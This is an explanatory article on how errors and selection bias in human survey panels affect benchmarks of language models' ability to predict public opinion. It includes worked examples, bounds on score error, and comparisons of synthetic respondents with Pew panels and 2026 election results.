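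PRISM applies the word "representative" only to its UK and US samples, which are matched to the census. It also includes smaller groups of people from many other countries, so the pooled sample of all participants does not match either census.

### When the most common answer becomes the correct one

Some benchmarks replace the share of people who gave each answer with a single correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues did this for 4,407 statements, such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up." Each Mechanical Turk worker judged 50 statements chosen at random, and each statement received about 23 judgments. The answer that at least half of a statement's raters gave was treated as correct.

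Of the 21 people who rated the statement about showing up, 12 (57%) agreed with it. Even if 57% of all workers agreed, most people would disagree in about a quarter of new random groups of 21. The majority for "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic" is much less likely to reverse, because 89% agreed.

Nguyen and colleagues gave each model a score for agreeing with the majority and predicting what most people would say, and 25 of the 35 models scored below the median worker. They argue that common sense is the set of beliefs a community shares, so a statement has no correct answer apart from what its members think. By that definition, their result applies to the community that rated the statements, paid workers on Mechanical Turk. These workers have a reputation for being young and liberal. An older or more conservative group might have formed different majorities on some statements,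 which could change the models' scores and ranking.

JEVal similarly tests national opinion, using 200 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. For each one, the model gets a survey question and the name of a country, and must choose the answer that was most common there. Duan and colleagues excluded questions on which two answers tied for first place.

Selection bias therefore matters most on questions where opinion is closely split. If 70% of respondents in a country chose one of two answers, an error of 5 points would not change which answer the benchmark marks as correct. But if 52% of respondents chose "yes" when the true share in the country was 49%, the benchmark would mark "yes" as correct, and a model that accurately predicted the majority's answer would get no credit.

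In the 400 PRISM questions, the model must predict which reply a particular participant preferred, or how highly they rated one, so selection bias does not affect the correct answers. GlobalOpinionQA and PRISM together make up about 5% of JEVal's 11,257 questions, and many of the others concern subjects such as medicine and law. A high overall score is therefore little evidence that a model can predict opinion. Duan and colleagues advise against treating their results as representative evidence about real populations.

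They also tested their model separately against the result of the 2024 US presidential election. The model predicted the votes of about 330,000 simulated people, based on real social-media users, and got the winner right in 47 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, DC). But it overestimated Kamala Harris's share of the vote, as did an older system and two trial runs with another model. The average overestimates ranged from 2 to 6 points. Errors in the reference data cannot explain this, because the predictions were compared with the official count. But the social-media users may have differed from the electorate, so the models may not be responsible for all of the error.

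### National opinion and connected opinion

An online survey of a whole country can badly misjudge opinion if few people there have internet access. In an invented country, 35% of people live in cities, and 60% of city-dwellers and 17% of villagers are online, or 32% of the population. City-dwellers then make up 66% of the people an online survey could reach, almost twice their true share. If 70% of city-dwellers and 40% of villagers support a policy, national support is about 51%, but the online survey will estimate it at about 60%.

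Giving each villager in the sample more weight would only partly solve this, because villagers who are online are likely to be younger, richer and better educated than those who are not.

The polling company Ipsos acknowledges this problem in its international surveys, which it runs mostly online. In its notes on methods, it warns that the samples in countries such as Brazil, Mexico and South Africa are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. It advises readers to treat the results as the views of the more "connected" part of each country. A benchmark that labelled the Brazilian results only as "Brazil" would omit this warning.

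GlobalOpinionQA is less exposed to this problem because both of its sources have relied heavily on in-person or phone interviews in poorer countries. One of them, the World Values Survey, remains a common choice for testing how well language models predict opinion. For instance, *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train and test models that answer on behalf of particular demographic groups.

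International comparisons can mix survey methods. The list of Pew polls that Suh and colleagues used shows that Pew ran the US part of its Global Attitudes surveys on the American Trends Panel in 2021, 2022 and 2023. A gap between the US and a country where Pew interviewed people face to face may therefore partly reflect the difference in survey method.

### Are platform users the right people to ask?

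A survey's target population is not always all of a nation's adults. A company designing an app, for example, needs to know what its likely users think. Leaving out people who never go online causes no coverage error in that survey, because they are not part of its target population. Weighting the sample to match all adults could make the result less accurate for the company's purpose.

Mao and colleagues argue more broadly for using social media, saying that people increasingly form and express their opinions there and that surveys remove the context that shapes those opinions. They also criticise benchmarks such as OpinionQA and SubPOP for focusing on politics, when much of what people discuss online is entertainment, technology and everyday life.

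MindVote consists of 1,959 Reddit and Weibo polls with more than 100 votes each, plus a machine-translated copy of each poll, for a total of 3,918. The model receives each question with notes about the platform, the topic and the events of the time. One Reddit poll from April 2025, on how threatened people felt by AI replacing their job, drew 6,567 votes.

This is a reasonable way to study opinion on social media, but the claims should cover only the people who voted, who are a narrower group than Reddit users. Only people who came across a poll could vote in it, and many of those probably scrolled past. According to MindVote's notes, 58% of Reddit's users are American and 46% are college-educated, but the voters in a particular poll may be quite different. The dataset does not include voters' age, sex or education, so researchers cannot use it to check or correct the mix of voters.

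The polls are not a random selection of what people discuss on the two platforms either. Mao and colleagues removed polls that an automatic filter rated as too toxic, partly to exclude very controversial subjects. They also removed those whose options had no natural order, such as a choice between favourite films.

Despite these limits, Mao and colleagues present MindVote as a test of whether models can predict public opinion before researchers pay for a large survey. To show that a model that accurately predicts Reddit votes can also predict public opinion, researchers would have to put the same questions to a good sample of the public and show that the model predicts those answers too. Chen and colleagues similarly recommend that anyone who uses simulated respondents claim accuracy only for the population and topics tested.

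The choice of target population also matters for one of MindVote's main findings. Models trained on SubPOP did worse on MindVote than general-purpose models from the same families. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the SubPOP version of Llama-2-13B scored 0.774 and the general-purpose version scored 0.807. Mao and colleagues conclude that training on surveys, which lack social context, makes models worse at predicting opinion in realistic settings.

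A simpler possible explanation is that SubPOP teaches models to predict the answers of US adults, while nearly half of MindVote's polls record votes on a Chinese platform. A model could learn the first task perfectly and still do badly on the second. Suh and colleagues also started from versions that had not been trained to follow instructions, whereas the general-purpose models had. A fairer test would compare each SubPOP model with the exact version it started from, using only the original English polls from Reddit.

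## How does an error in the human data change a model's score?

When a survey is wrong about the public, a model's distance from the survey's answers differs from its distance from public opinion. The size of the survey's error limits how wrong any one score can be, but even a modest error can give the worse of two models the better score.

### How wrong a score can be

The benchmark reports the distance d(m,s) between the model's predicted answer shares, m, and the sample's answer shares, s. The real distance is d(m,p), where p denotes the population's answer shares.

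Total variation distance and the 1-Wasserstein distance are both distances in the strict mathematical sense. One consequence is that going from one set of shares to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly, a rule known as the triangle inequality. Using it twice gives

d(m,s) ≤ d(m,p) + d(s,p)

d(m,p) ≤ d(m,s) + d(s,p)

By the first line, the measured distance can be larger than the real one by at most d(s,p). By the second, it can be smaller by at most the same amount. Together they give

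|d(m,s) − d(m,p)| ≤ d(s,p)

If a panel is off by 6 points, every model's measured distance is within 6 points of its real distance. This holds whatever caused the panel's error, including bogus respondents and missing people. It also holds for distances averaged over many questions, if d(s,p) is the panel's average error over those questions.

Benchmarks often rescale the distance, and the limit has to be rescaled with it. OpinionQA divides the 1-Wasserstein distance by N − 1, so the panel's error gets divided by N − 1 too. *SimBench* reports

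score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / U)

where U is the average distance between the human answers and an even split among the options. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that does no better than an even split scores about 0. Dividing by U magnifies the panel's error. If U were 0.30, for example, a panel error of 0.03 could move a model's score by 10 points. (U itself comes from the human answers, so it would change slightly as well, but all models share the same U and it cannot change their order.)

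Some measures, such as squared error and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, do not obey the triangle inequality, although the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence does.

Because of this limit, the survey's error matters little when the survey is much more accurate than the model. This situation may be common, since *Synthetic social data* (2025) found that even small and biased human samples usually came closer to the World Values Survey's answers than six language models did. If a model is off by 20 points and the panel by 3, the model's measured distance from the panel is between 17 and 23 points, so the model still scores poorly.

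### When two models change places

Comparing two models is harder, because the same survey error can make one of them look better and the other look worse. Suppose model A has the smaller measured distance. Model A is certain to be closer to the public too if the measured gap, d(B,s) − d(A,s), is more than twice the panel's error:

d(A,p) ≤ d(A,s) + d(s,p) < d(B,s) − d(s,p) ≤ d(B,p)

The steps at either end apply the limit to each model in turn, and the middle step restates the assumption about the gap.

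The gap is too small in this example. The public is evenly split on a yes/no question, but support in a panel is 56%.

| | Predicted support | Distance from the panel (56%) | Distance from the public (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 57% | 1 point | 7 points |
| Model B | 51% | 5 points | 1 point |

The benchmark ranks model A 4 points ahead of model B, when B is really 6 points ahead. Since the panel is off by 6 points, only a measured gap of more than 12 would have guaranteed the correct ranking.

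That threshold cannot be lower. If A had predicted 60% and B 40%, A's error measured against the panel would have been exactly 12 points smaller than B's (4 points versus 16), although both predictions would have been 10 points from the truth.

With a smaller gap, the order could be wrong but isn't always. For a yes/no question, the order reverses exactly when the panel's figure and the true figure fall on opposite sides of the midpoint between the two predictions, because each model is closer to any figure on its own side. In the table, the midpoint between A and B is 54%. The panel's 56% is on A's side and the true 50% is on B's, so the order reverses. If A had predicted 45%, the midpoint would have been 48%, and both figures would have been on B's side, so the panel's error would not have changed the order.

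Benchmark users rarely know how far off their survey is, but they can work out how accurate it must be to guarantee the order of two models. Suh and colleagues trained four models on SubPOP and tested them on OpinionQA. The models' average distances from the human answers ranged from 0.094 to 0.106. The order of the best and worst models is guaranteed only if the panel's average error is less than half the gap between them, which is 0.006, or 0.6 points on a yes/no question. Pew's probability-based panels were off by an average of 2.6 points on questions where the true figure is known.

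The finding that training helps is more reliable. Training reduced the four models' distances by 0.044 to 0.068 compared with the best prompts, so the condition holds if the panel's error on a yes/no question is below 2.2 to 3.4 points, depending on the model. A good panel might have an error that small for adults as a whole, but probably not for every small group.

### Models that lean the same way as the panel

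So far the direction of a model's error has not mattered, but in the example A did well because it overestimated support, just as the panel did. Squared error shows this most clearly. For a yes/no question, let p, s and m now stand for the percentage who say yes. Write e = m − p for the model's real error and b = s − p for the panel's. The benchmark measures m − s, which equals e − b, and so

(m − s)² = (e − b)² = e² − 2eb + b²

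The first term, e², is the model's real squared error. The last, b², adds the same amount to every model's measured error. The middle term lowers the measured error when the model and the panel err in the same direction, because e and b then have the same sign, and raises it when they err in opposite directions. With a panel that is 6 points too high, five models would score as follows.

| Model's real error | Real squared error | Measured squared error |
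|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36 |
| 1 point too high (model B) | 1 | 25 |
| 6 points too high | 36 | 0 |
| 7 points too high (model A) | 49 | 1 |
| 7 points too low | 49 | 169 |

The last two models are equally wrong, but one appears almost perfect and the other very inaccurate. A model gets an undeservedly good score only if its error is in the same direction as the panel's and more than half as large, because only then is 2eb greater than b². Model B's error is in the same direction as the panel's but is only one point, so the model looks worse than it is.

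Over many questions, the difference between two models' average squared errors is the real difference minus twice the average of (m_A − m_B) × b. If the panel's errors point in unrelated directions from one question to the next, these products tend to cancel and the models' ranking is likely to stay the same. The products do not cancel, even if the benchmark adds more questions, when the panel always has too many people of one kind and one model's answers resemble theirs more than the other's do.

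Errors due to chance are easier to deal with than selection bias. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, use a similar expansion for reference data drawn at random, whose error averages zero over repeated samples. In one test, scoring an estimate against a small held-out sample made its error look four times as large as it was, because that sample had its own errors. They could estimate this extra error from the sample and subtract it. Researchers cannot estimate a panel's selection bias this way, because the panel has no answers from the people it missed.

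### Which way do models lean?

Santurkar and colleagues found that models tuned with human feedback were closer to the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans than untuned models were. The tuned model text-davinci-003 had an alignment score of 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with people who called themselves very conservative. The untuned model j1-grande leaned slightly the other way, with 0.81 for the very conservative and 0.78 for the very liberal. The lean varied by topic, and even the tuned models gave conservative answers on religion.

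Newer models also mostly lean left. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in role-played scenarios, and seven were clearly left of centre. The exception was xAI's Grok, whose average was slightly right of centre but not significantly different from neutral. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined which arguments models raise in open-ended answers. On economic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o began with a left-wing argument about 60% of the time, and Grok 4 did so 52% of the time.

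How far left a model appears depends on the test. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave models a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with politicians, and they agreed most with parties on the left. On 48 real Swiss referendums, a majority of the same models agreed most with centre and centre-right parties. A model that appears neutral may just be answering erratically. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found a left-libertarian tendency among larger instruction-tuned models, and warns that a position near the centre mainly means there was little political signal to detect.

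Most of these studies tested the opinions models express by default, whereas a benchmark tests how well they predict other people's answers. A model's default answers could lean left even if it predicts conservatives' answers accurately. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it compared synthetic respondents with people who answered the same questions. The table shows how far the average synthetic answer was from the average human one, in standard deviations of the human answers.

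| Question | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Government should reduce income differences | +0.48 | +0.47 |
| Worry about climate change | +0.43 | +0.14 |
| Immigrants make the country a better place | −0.27 | +0.73 |
| Most people can be trusted | −0.56 | +0.49 |
| Interest in politics | +0.79 | +0.64 |

Both models overestimated support for redistribution and concern about the climate, but they erred in opposite directions on immigration. Describing the models as "left-leaning" is therefore too crude to establish which one will score higher against a particular panel.

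Political interest may matter more than ideology. Both models greatly overestimated people's interest in politics. The most common answer to that question accounted for 35% of the human responses, but 80% of Gemini's and 89% of GPT-5-mini's. Online panels tend to include too many politically engaged people, so a model that overestimates the public's political engagement would often score better against panel data than against a representative sample.

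The same panel error could raise one model's score on trust questions and lower another's. In the Slovenian comparison, members of both online panels were less trusting than people in traditional surveys. If a benchmark's panel erred in the same direction, it would favour Gemini, which underestimates trust, over GPT-5-mini, which overestimates it. Other OpenAI models may also overestimate trust. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that digital twins built on GPT-4.1 were more likely than their human counterparts to answer that people are fair and can be trusted.

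If a panel leans left, as both Slovenian panels did, a left-leaning model would score too high on most political questions. Religion could be an exception, because those panels also had too few religious people. A model with conservative views on religion would score too low against such a panel.

### Population shares, subgroup shares and individual answers

When a model predicts the answers of a whole population, all of the panel's error affects the model's score. If researchers leave out the survey's weights, this includes errors that the weights would have reduced. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), for example, compares synthetic respondents with the unweighted answers of 5,441 people in the 2020 American National Election Studies.

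Scoring each subgroup separately removes one source of error. If a panel has too many graduates, its overall shares will lean towards graduates' opinions, but the excess won't distort the shares for graduates alone. Those shares can still be wrong if the graduates who join panels differ from those who don't. The limit and the ranking condition then apply within each group, using the panel's error for that group instead of its overall error. In Pew's comparison of six samples, the opt-in samples were off by 5.8 points for all adults but 11.2 for adults under 30. With errors of that size on yes/no questions, two models' measured scores would have to differ by about 12 points to be sure of their order for all adults, and by more than 22 points for adults under 30.

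Selection within groups can also distort the differences between them. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy. A panel attracts people who care a lot about politics and follow their party more closely, so it records 66% and 34%. Measured against the panel, a model that correctly predicts 60% and 40% is 6 points off in both groups, while a model that exaggerates the divide and predicts 68% and 32% is only 2 points off, although its real error is 8 points. If the parties are equal in size, overall support is 50% in the population, in the panel and in both models' predictions, so checking the panel's overall figure would not reveal the problem.

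Models seem prone to treating people as typical members of their groups. Peng and colleagues compared digital twins given a person's answers to more than 500 questions with twins given only the person's demographic traits. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of the two kinds of twin differed by 0.13 on average, while the answers of the twins given more information differed from those of the real people by 0.25.

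A test can avoid rewarding an exaggerated divide by scoring only the pattern of differences between groups. In *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate how far each group's answers depart from the overall answers, for both the humans and the model, and then correlate the two. An error that shifts every group by the same amount does not affect this measure. Neither does an error that stretches every difference by the same factor, because correlation does not depend on scale. In the example, both models would get a perfect correlation of 1, so the measure would neither favour the exaggerating model nor reveal the exaggeration. Errors that differ from group to group in less regular ways would still affect it.

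For individual answers, selection bias matters only once someone averages a model's accuracy across the panel. With two groups, such as graduates and everyone else, the error in that average is

(graduates' share of the panel − their share of the population) × (accuracy for graduates − accuracy for others)

Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views. A panel with too many graduates would make the twins look more accurate than they would be for the public, and one with too few moderates would make them look less accurate.

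The mix of people in a panel can change which of two models scores higher if each model is better at predicting a different group. In the invented example below, graduates make up 60% of the panel but 40% of the population.

| | Accuracy for graduates | Accuracy for others | Average on the panel | Average in the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

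Such small differences matter because the scores of real methods are often that close together. In Peng and colleagues' 19 studies, twins with full information about a person had an average accuracy of 0.748. The same model without that information reached 0.734, and random answers reached 0.629.

Publishing accuracy separately for each group would let readers recalculate the average for a different mix of groups. This would not correct the bias if, within a group, people who join panels are easier to predict than people who don't. Those who join might, for example, have firmer opinions or follow their party more closely.

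Rankings based on people's preferences also change with who takes part. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), participants rated replies from 21 language models. Compared with the overall ranking, one model dropped four places among participants in the United States, another dropped seven in Asia, and a third rose seven in Africa. PRISM measures which replies people like, not whether models can predict their opinions, and participants in different regions may have raised different topics. Even so, recruiting in only one of these places would have produced a different ranking.

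### Training and testing on the same panel

A model may share a panel's lean by accident, but researchers can also train the lean into it through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular kind of data. For opinion prediction, these data are often answers from a survey panel. Researchers then usually test the model on panel members whose answers they held back from training. This test shows whether the model has learned patterns that apply beyond the people it trained on, but it cannot reveal what all the panel's members have in common, because the same selection process brought in both groups.

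A model that learned the panel's shares exactly would have a measured distance of zero, apart from chance. Its real distance would be d(s,p), the panel's full error, so the measured distance would understate the real one by as much as the limit allows.

Ma and colleagues' results show how well a method can score when its survey data come only from the panel. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on answers to 174 questions from two American Trends Panel polls, then had it answer as panel members who were not in the training data. They compared the distribution of its answers with that of everyone who took the polls, including the members used for training.

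| Method | Divergence from the panel's answers (0 is perfect) | Individual answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.169 | 40% |
| Training on individual answers | 0.104 | 52% |
| Training on individual answers and group shares | 0.068 | 52% |
| Training on answer shares only | 0.0075 | 47% |
| Copying the panel's overall shares for everyone | 0.0071 | 46% |

The last row, which uses no language model, applies the overall shares among the training members to every person, whatever their age or party. It has the lowest divergence of all. Ma and colleagues include it to show that a low divergence is not evidence that a model captures differences between groups. Nor is a low divergence evidence that a model is accurate about the public. If the panel overstated support for a policy by 6 points, the copied shares would overstate it by the same amount and score just as well. Ma and colleagues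 acknowledge that their reference shares are unweighted and describe the panel's respondents, not the US population.

They also tested the model on 65 new questions from a third poll. That poll used the same panel and possibly some of the same people, so a skew that affects many topics could also be present in its answers.

To find out whether models pick up a sample's skew, researchers have to train them on one kind of person and test them on another. Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning from Convenience Samples*, using a face-to-face survey about the 2017 German election. They fine-tuned models on students only, on residents of the state of Thuringia only, or on unemployed people only, and then had each model predict the votes of a random fifth of all respondents.

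The models trained on Thuringians predicted too many votes for the centre-right CDU/CSU and too few for the Greens, much like their training sample. Those trained on unemployed people predicted too many non-voters. The models fine-tuned on students came close to the true vote shares, despite their unusual training data, when the description of each person included the party that person identified with. Without that information, they predicted too many non-voters and too many votes for left-leaning parties, as among the students.

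A skewed sample often skews a model's predictions, but good information about the people being predicted can prevent this. Holtdirk and colleagues could see the errors only because they tested on a random part of the whole survey. If they had tested the Thuringian models on other Thuringians, the extra votes they predicted for the CDU/CSU would have counted as correct. Their samples were much more lopsided than a national panel, so the effect in an ordinary benchmark should be smaller.

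The results for SubPOP suggest that the effect can be small, since Suh and colleagues' models improved about as much on the General Social Survey as on Pew's panel. A few points of skew could still change the ranking of models with scores as close as those four.

### An experiment with biased samples from PRISM

Researchers usually can't measure how selection bias changes a score, because they rarely know the right answer. Kawano and colleagues knew it because they treated the 68,371 rated replies in PRISM as the complete record of an AI service, so the true average rating was the average of them all. They then used only some of the ratings to estimate average satisfaction in 63 categories of conversation.

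Kawano and colleagues drew biased samples in which replies that participants had chosen over the alternatives were about half as likely to be included as replies they had rejected. Participants rated chosen replies 82 out of 100 on average and rejected ones 54, so the samples made the service look worse than it was. When the sample contained 5% of the ratings, the correlation between a reply's rating and its inclusion had a magnitude of only about 0.03. They put the resulting error at about the level of a typical opt-in survey.

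If about 40% of the replies were chosen, which fits the reported figures, the true average would be about 65 and the biased samples would average about 61. That gap does not depend on the number of ratings, and in the experiment the error persisted as the samples grew. The 95% confidence intervals from the biased samples contained the true averages far less than 95% of the time. With random samples from the same data, intervals from several methods contained the true averages 94 to 96% of the time.

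Adding a language model's predictions did not solve the problem. In prediction-powered inference, a model predicts every rating, and researchers correct the average prediction by the model's average error on the ratings they have collected. Here those ratings came disproportionately from rejected replies. The model predicted a difference of only about 5 points between chosen and rejected replies, when the real difference was 28, so it tended to rate the rejected ones too highly. The correction was therefore too large and brought the estimate back down.

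The experiment selected replies, whereas selection bias in a survey concerns people, and it measured satisfaction with AI systems instead of political or social opinions. Kawano and colleagues also chose the strength of the bias, so the experiment does not show how biased real evaluations are. Someone with only the biased ratings could not have found the error by examining them. Kawano and colleagues recommend that evaluators draw their samples at random from the start.

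## Are models' errors larger than those of the surveys that judge them?

A survey's errors matter less when the model's errors are much larger. In a large recent test by Pew Research Center, the model's errors were several times the panel's likely error. In forecasts of the 2026 US Senate elections, model errors were only slightly larger than those of polls of people.

### Pew's test of digital twins

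In September 2026, Smith and five colleagues at Pew published a test of digital twins of members of the American Trends Panel. *Pew test finds AI survey stand-ins miss public opinion by 12 points* (2026), a news report by Fingerlakes1.com, describes the method. Pew made one twin for each person who had taken part in three of its surveys. For each twin, a language model received the person's demographic details and earlier answers to the questions Pew uses to sort Americans into political types. The model then answered nearly 300 questions in the same order and language as the person had.

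The twins' answers differed from the people's by 12 percentage points on average. The average error was above 15 points on about 28% of the questions, and the error was over 40 points for some answer options. The table gives some of the news report's examples. Most of the party figures include people who only lean towards the party.

| Question | Group | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's performance, January 2026 | All adults | 37% | 46% |
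| Approve of Trump's performance, April 2026 | All adults | 34% | 46% |
| Immigration officers should be allowed to cover their faces at work | Republicans | 67% | 35% |
| Favourable view of Israel | Republicans | 58% | Over 90% |
| Billionaires are bad for the country | Democrats | 45% | At least 80% |
| At least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup | Hispanic adults | 42% | 97% |

Trump's approval fell by 3 points between January and April, but the twins' estimate did not change. In particular, it did not reflect a decline among Republicans. One possible reason is that a profile of someone's past answers does not show whether they later changed their mind.

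Some of the 12-point gap between the twins and the American Trends Panel may be the panel's own error. Pew Research Center (2023) found that probability-based panels were off by 2.6 points on average, and both this figure and the 12 points appear to average the errors over the answer options. If the panel was off by 2.6 points on these questions too, the twins were between 9.4 and 14.6 points from the public. The panel may well be less accurate on opinions than on the facts Pew could check, but even if it were off by 5.8 points, the average for opt-in samples, the twins would still be at least 6.2 points from the public.

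For groups, it is even safer to conclude that models' errors are larger than those of surveys. Probability-based panels were off by an average of 3.6 points for Hispanic adults and opt-in samples by 10.8, both far below the 55-point gap on the World Cup.

Pew's design also keeps much of the selection bias out of the comparison. Each twin represents a particular panel member, so if the panel has too many graduates, so does the set of twins. The 12 points therefore mostly measure how badly the model imitated these people. A synthetic poll built from the same twins would have both the model's errors and the panel's skew.

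Smith says the twins' errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults. According to the news report, the twins also did especially badly at reproducing the answers of people who had not attended college and people who rarely or never use the internet. Online panels tend to include too few people from these last two groups. A benchmark that took its correct answers from a typical opt-in panel would include fewer of the people the twins imitate worst, and the twins would probably look more accurate.

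Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, also reports that twins tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. For example, nearly all the twins who had heard of data centers considered them bad for home energy costs, the environment and nearby residents' quality of life. Among real people who had heard of them, the shares ranged from 41% to 53%.

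This could happen even if the model estimated each person's likely opinion fairly well. Suppose 100 people have similar profiles, and each has a 60% chance of saying yes. About 60 will say yes, but if every twin gives the most likely answer for its profile, all 100 will say yes.

An error in the panel is unlikely to explain why the twins exaggerate the distance between the parties. The panel has too many politically active members, so it probably overstates that distance itself. If so, the twins exaggerate it even more than the comparison suggests.

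Pew's work depends on interviewing people, which it says is essential to measuring public opinion. Verasight and Prolific, which ran some of the other tests, sell access to human respondents. None of them is a neutral judge of synthetic polls, although a commercial interest seems unlikely to produce gaps of 30 points or more.

### How much the method changes the error

The size of a language model's error varies with the system and the question. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a report for Verasight, Morris, Leff and Enns describe four experiments with methods popular in the industry. A system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval, where Pew's twins had missed by 9 and 12. It came within 1.8 points on which party people wanted to vote for in the congressional elections. But on newer or less prominent questions it was off by as much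 as 12.8 points.

Pollsters often ask about presidential approval, so a model's training data may include many recent results. A small error on such a question is weak evidence that the model will accurately predict answers to questions nobody has asked before, where a synthetic poll would be most useful.

When Morris and colleagues increased the number of synthetic respondents from 500 to 5,000, the error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. As with a biased human panel, adding respondents could not remove the bias. Using newer models, combining several models and adding live news did not help either, and some of these changes made the answers worse.

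Trivial changes to a prompt can shift a model's estimates by more than the error in a decent survey. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that changing the order of the facts about respondents, while keeping the facts and wording the same, could move estimates of overall public opinion by 10 points or more. The ranking of two models tested with a single prompt might therefore reverse under another, equally reasonable one, even if the human data were perfect. They also found that performance dropped substantially for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. This counts against some people's hope that models would be most useful for groups that are hard to reach.

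Researchers at Prolific surveyed 996 US participants and tried to reproduce the results with a model. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that simulating individuals from demographic descriptions produced three times as much error as asking the model for the overall result.

Both sets of predictions were compared with Prolific's own sample, but the difference between them is large enough that the ranking would hold even if the sample had quite a lot of error. If the smaller measured distance is x, the larger is 3x and the gap between them is 2x. A ranking is guaranteed when the gap is more than twice the survey's error, so this one holds as long as the sample's error is less than x (provided the measure is a true distance). For example, if asking for the overall result gave a measured error of 5 points, the simulated individuals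 would be 15 points off, and the ranking would hold even if the sample were wrong by nearly 5 points.

Other tests report accuracy for individual answers, which is not directly comparable with an error in percentage points. In a simulation of a Chilean probability survey, more than 90% of the models' answers about trust matched the respondents' own, though results varied considerably between questions. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick did about equally well, and the match was best for people aged 45 to 59.

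A model that predicts 90% of individual answers correctly on a yes/no question can still be up to 10 points off on the share of the sample that said yes. If its wrong answers are evenly divided between people who said yes and people who said no, they cancel and the predicted share is exactly right. If they all go one way, the share is 10 points off. For example, if 90% of a sample says it distrusts political parties, a model that answers "distrust" for everyone is 90% accurate but predicts a share of 100%, and it doesn't distinguish people who trust parties from people who don't. A model can therefore be highly accurate on a lopsided question and still have an error nearly as large as the one Pew found.

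### Tests against the 2026 election results

Elections provide a correct answer that does not depend on any panel. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) reports that polls of people before the November 2026 congressional elections got the direction right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage.

A vote count reflects turnout as well as opinion, though. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, notes that surveys capture people's preferences between candidates fairly well but are much worse at predicting who will vote. People tend to describe what they hope to do rather than what they will do. The problem is worse in midterm elections, which often have lower turnout. Suppose all adults prefer one party by 54% to 46%, but the people who actually vote split evenly. A model that described all adults perfectly would miss the election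 margin by 8 points.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026), also by Morris, Leff and Enns, tested a model on 14 competitive Senate races. The researchers fixed the forecasts five weeks before election day, so the model's training data could not have included the results. For each state, they drew 1,000 descriptions of people from a table of 21 million combinations of traits. They had adjusted the table to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for how many people identify with each party. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol gave the probability that each described person would vote for each candidate.

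The comparison uses polling averages from the same day and preliminary returns from two days after the election.

| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the margin between the two parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The first row gives root-mean-square errors. The researchers squared the error in each race, averaged the squares and took the square root, so large misses count for more than they would in an ordinary average.

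These figures are errors in the margin between two parties, which makes them look closer to Pew's 12 points than they are. If two parties each win 50% of the vote and a forecast gives them 52% and 48%, each share is off by 2 points but the margin is off by 4. Halving the errors gives about 4.2 points for the synthetic forecasts and 3.2 for the polls, a difference of one point.

It is also possible to separate the lean from the rest of the error:

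(root-mean-square error)² = (average lean)² + (spread of the errors around that lean)²

For the synthetic forecasts, subtracting 5.7² (32.5) from 8.3² (68.9) and taking the square root leaves a spread of about 6 points. The same calculation for the polls leaves about 5. If someone had known each method's average lean in advance and subtracted it, the two would have distinguished between states almost equally well. Most of the polls' advantage came from leaning less towards Republicans.

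Fourteen races in one year are not much evidence for a difference of this size, particularly since the errors tended to go in the same direction. The number of correctly predicted winners differs by only one race. Verasight also benefits when synthetic polls do worse, and another company's system might have done better than Verasight's. Still, Morris and colleagues consider elections arguably the best case for synthetic polls, and even there the model did not beat the polls.

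Scoring the same forecasts against the human polls would have hidden two-thirds of their lean towards Republicans, because the polls leaned the same way. Measured against the vote count, the forecasts leaned Republican by 5.7 points and the polls by 3.8. Measured against the polls, the forecasts would have appeared to lean by only 1.9 points.

The test is not purely a comparison of a model with surveys either, because the synthetic forecasts relied on Pew's survey figures for party identification. The forecasts may also have stayed too close to the result of the 2024 election, which Trump won. The largest errors were among young voters, independents who lean to neither party and people who did not vote in 2024. How these people will vote next time is hard to predict from a past vote or a party label.

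There is no official count of how each group of voters voted, so Morris and colleagues compared the forecasts for groups with the CNN Voter Poll. The model mostly got the direction of the divides between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but made the divides too small. Pew had found that twins make them too large.

The way the answers were collected may explain part of the difference. Verasight added up probabilities, which avoids the exaggeration that arises when every twin picks its most likely answer. The two studies also used different questions, profiles and reference surveys.

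The survey behind Verasight's finding also calls for some caution, because Verasight may have supplied part of the data. The company's website lists it as a primary data contributor to The Voter Poll by SSRS, which appears to be the same survey. If so, any exaggerated divides among Verasight's respondents would carry into the group results treated as correct and make the model's divides look too small.

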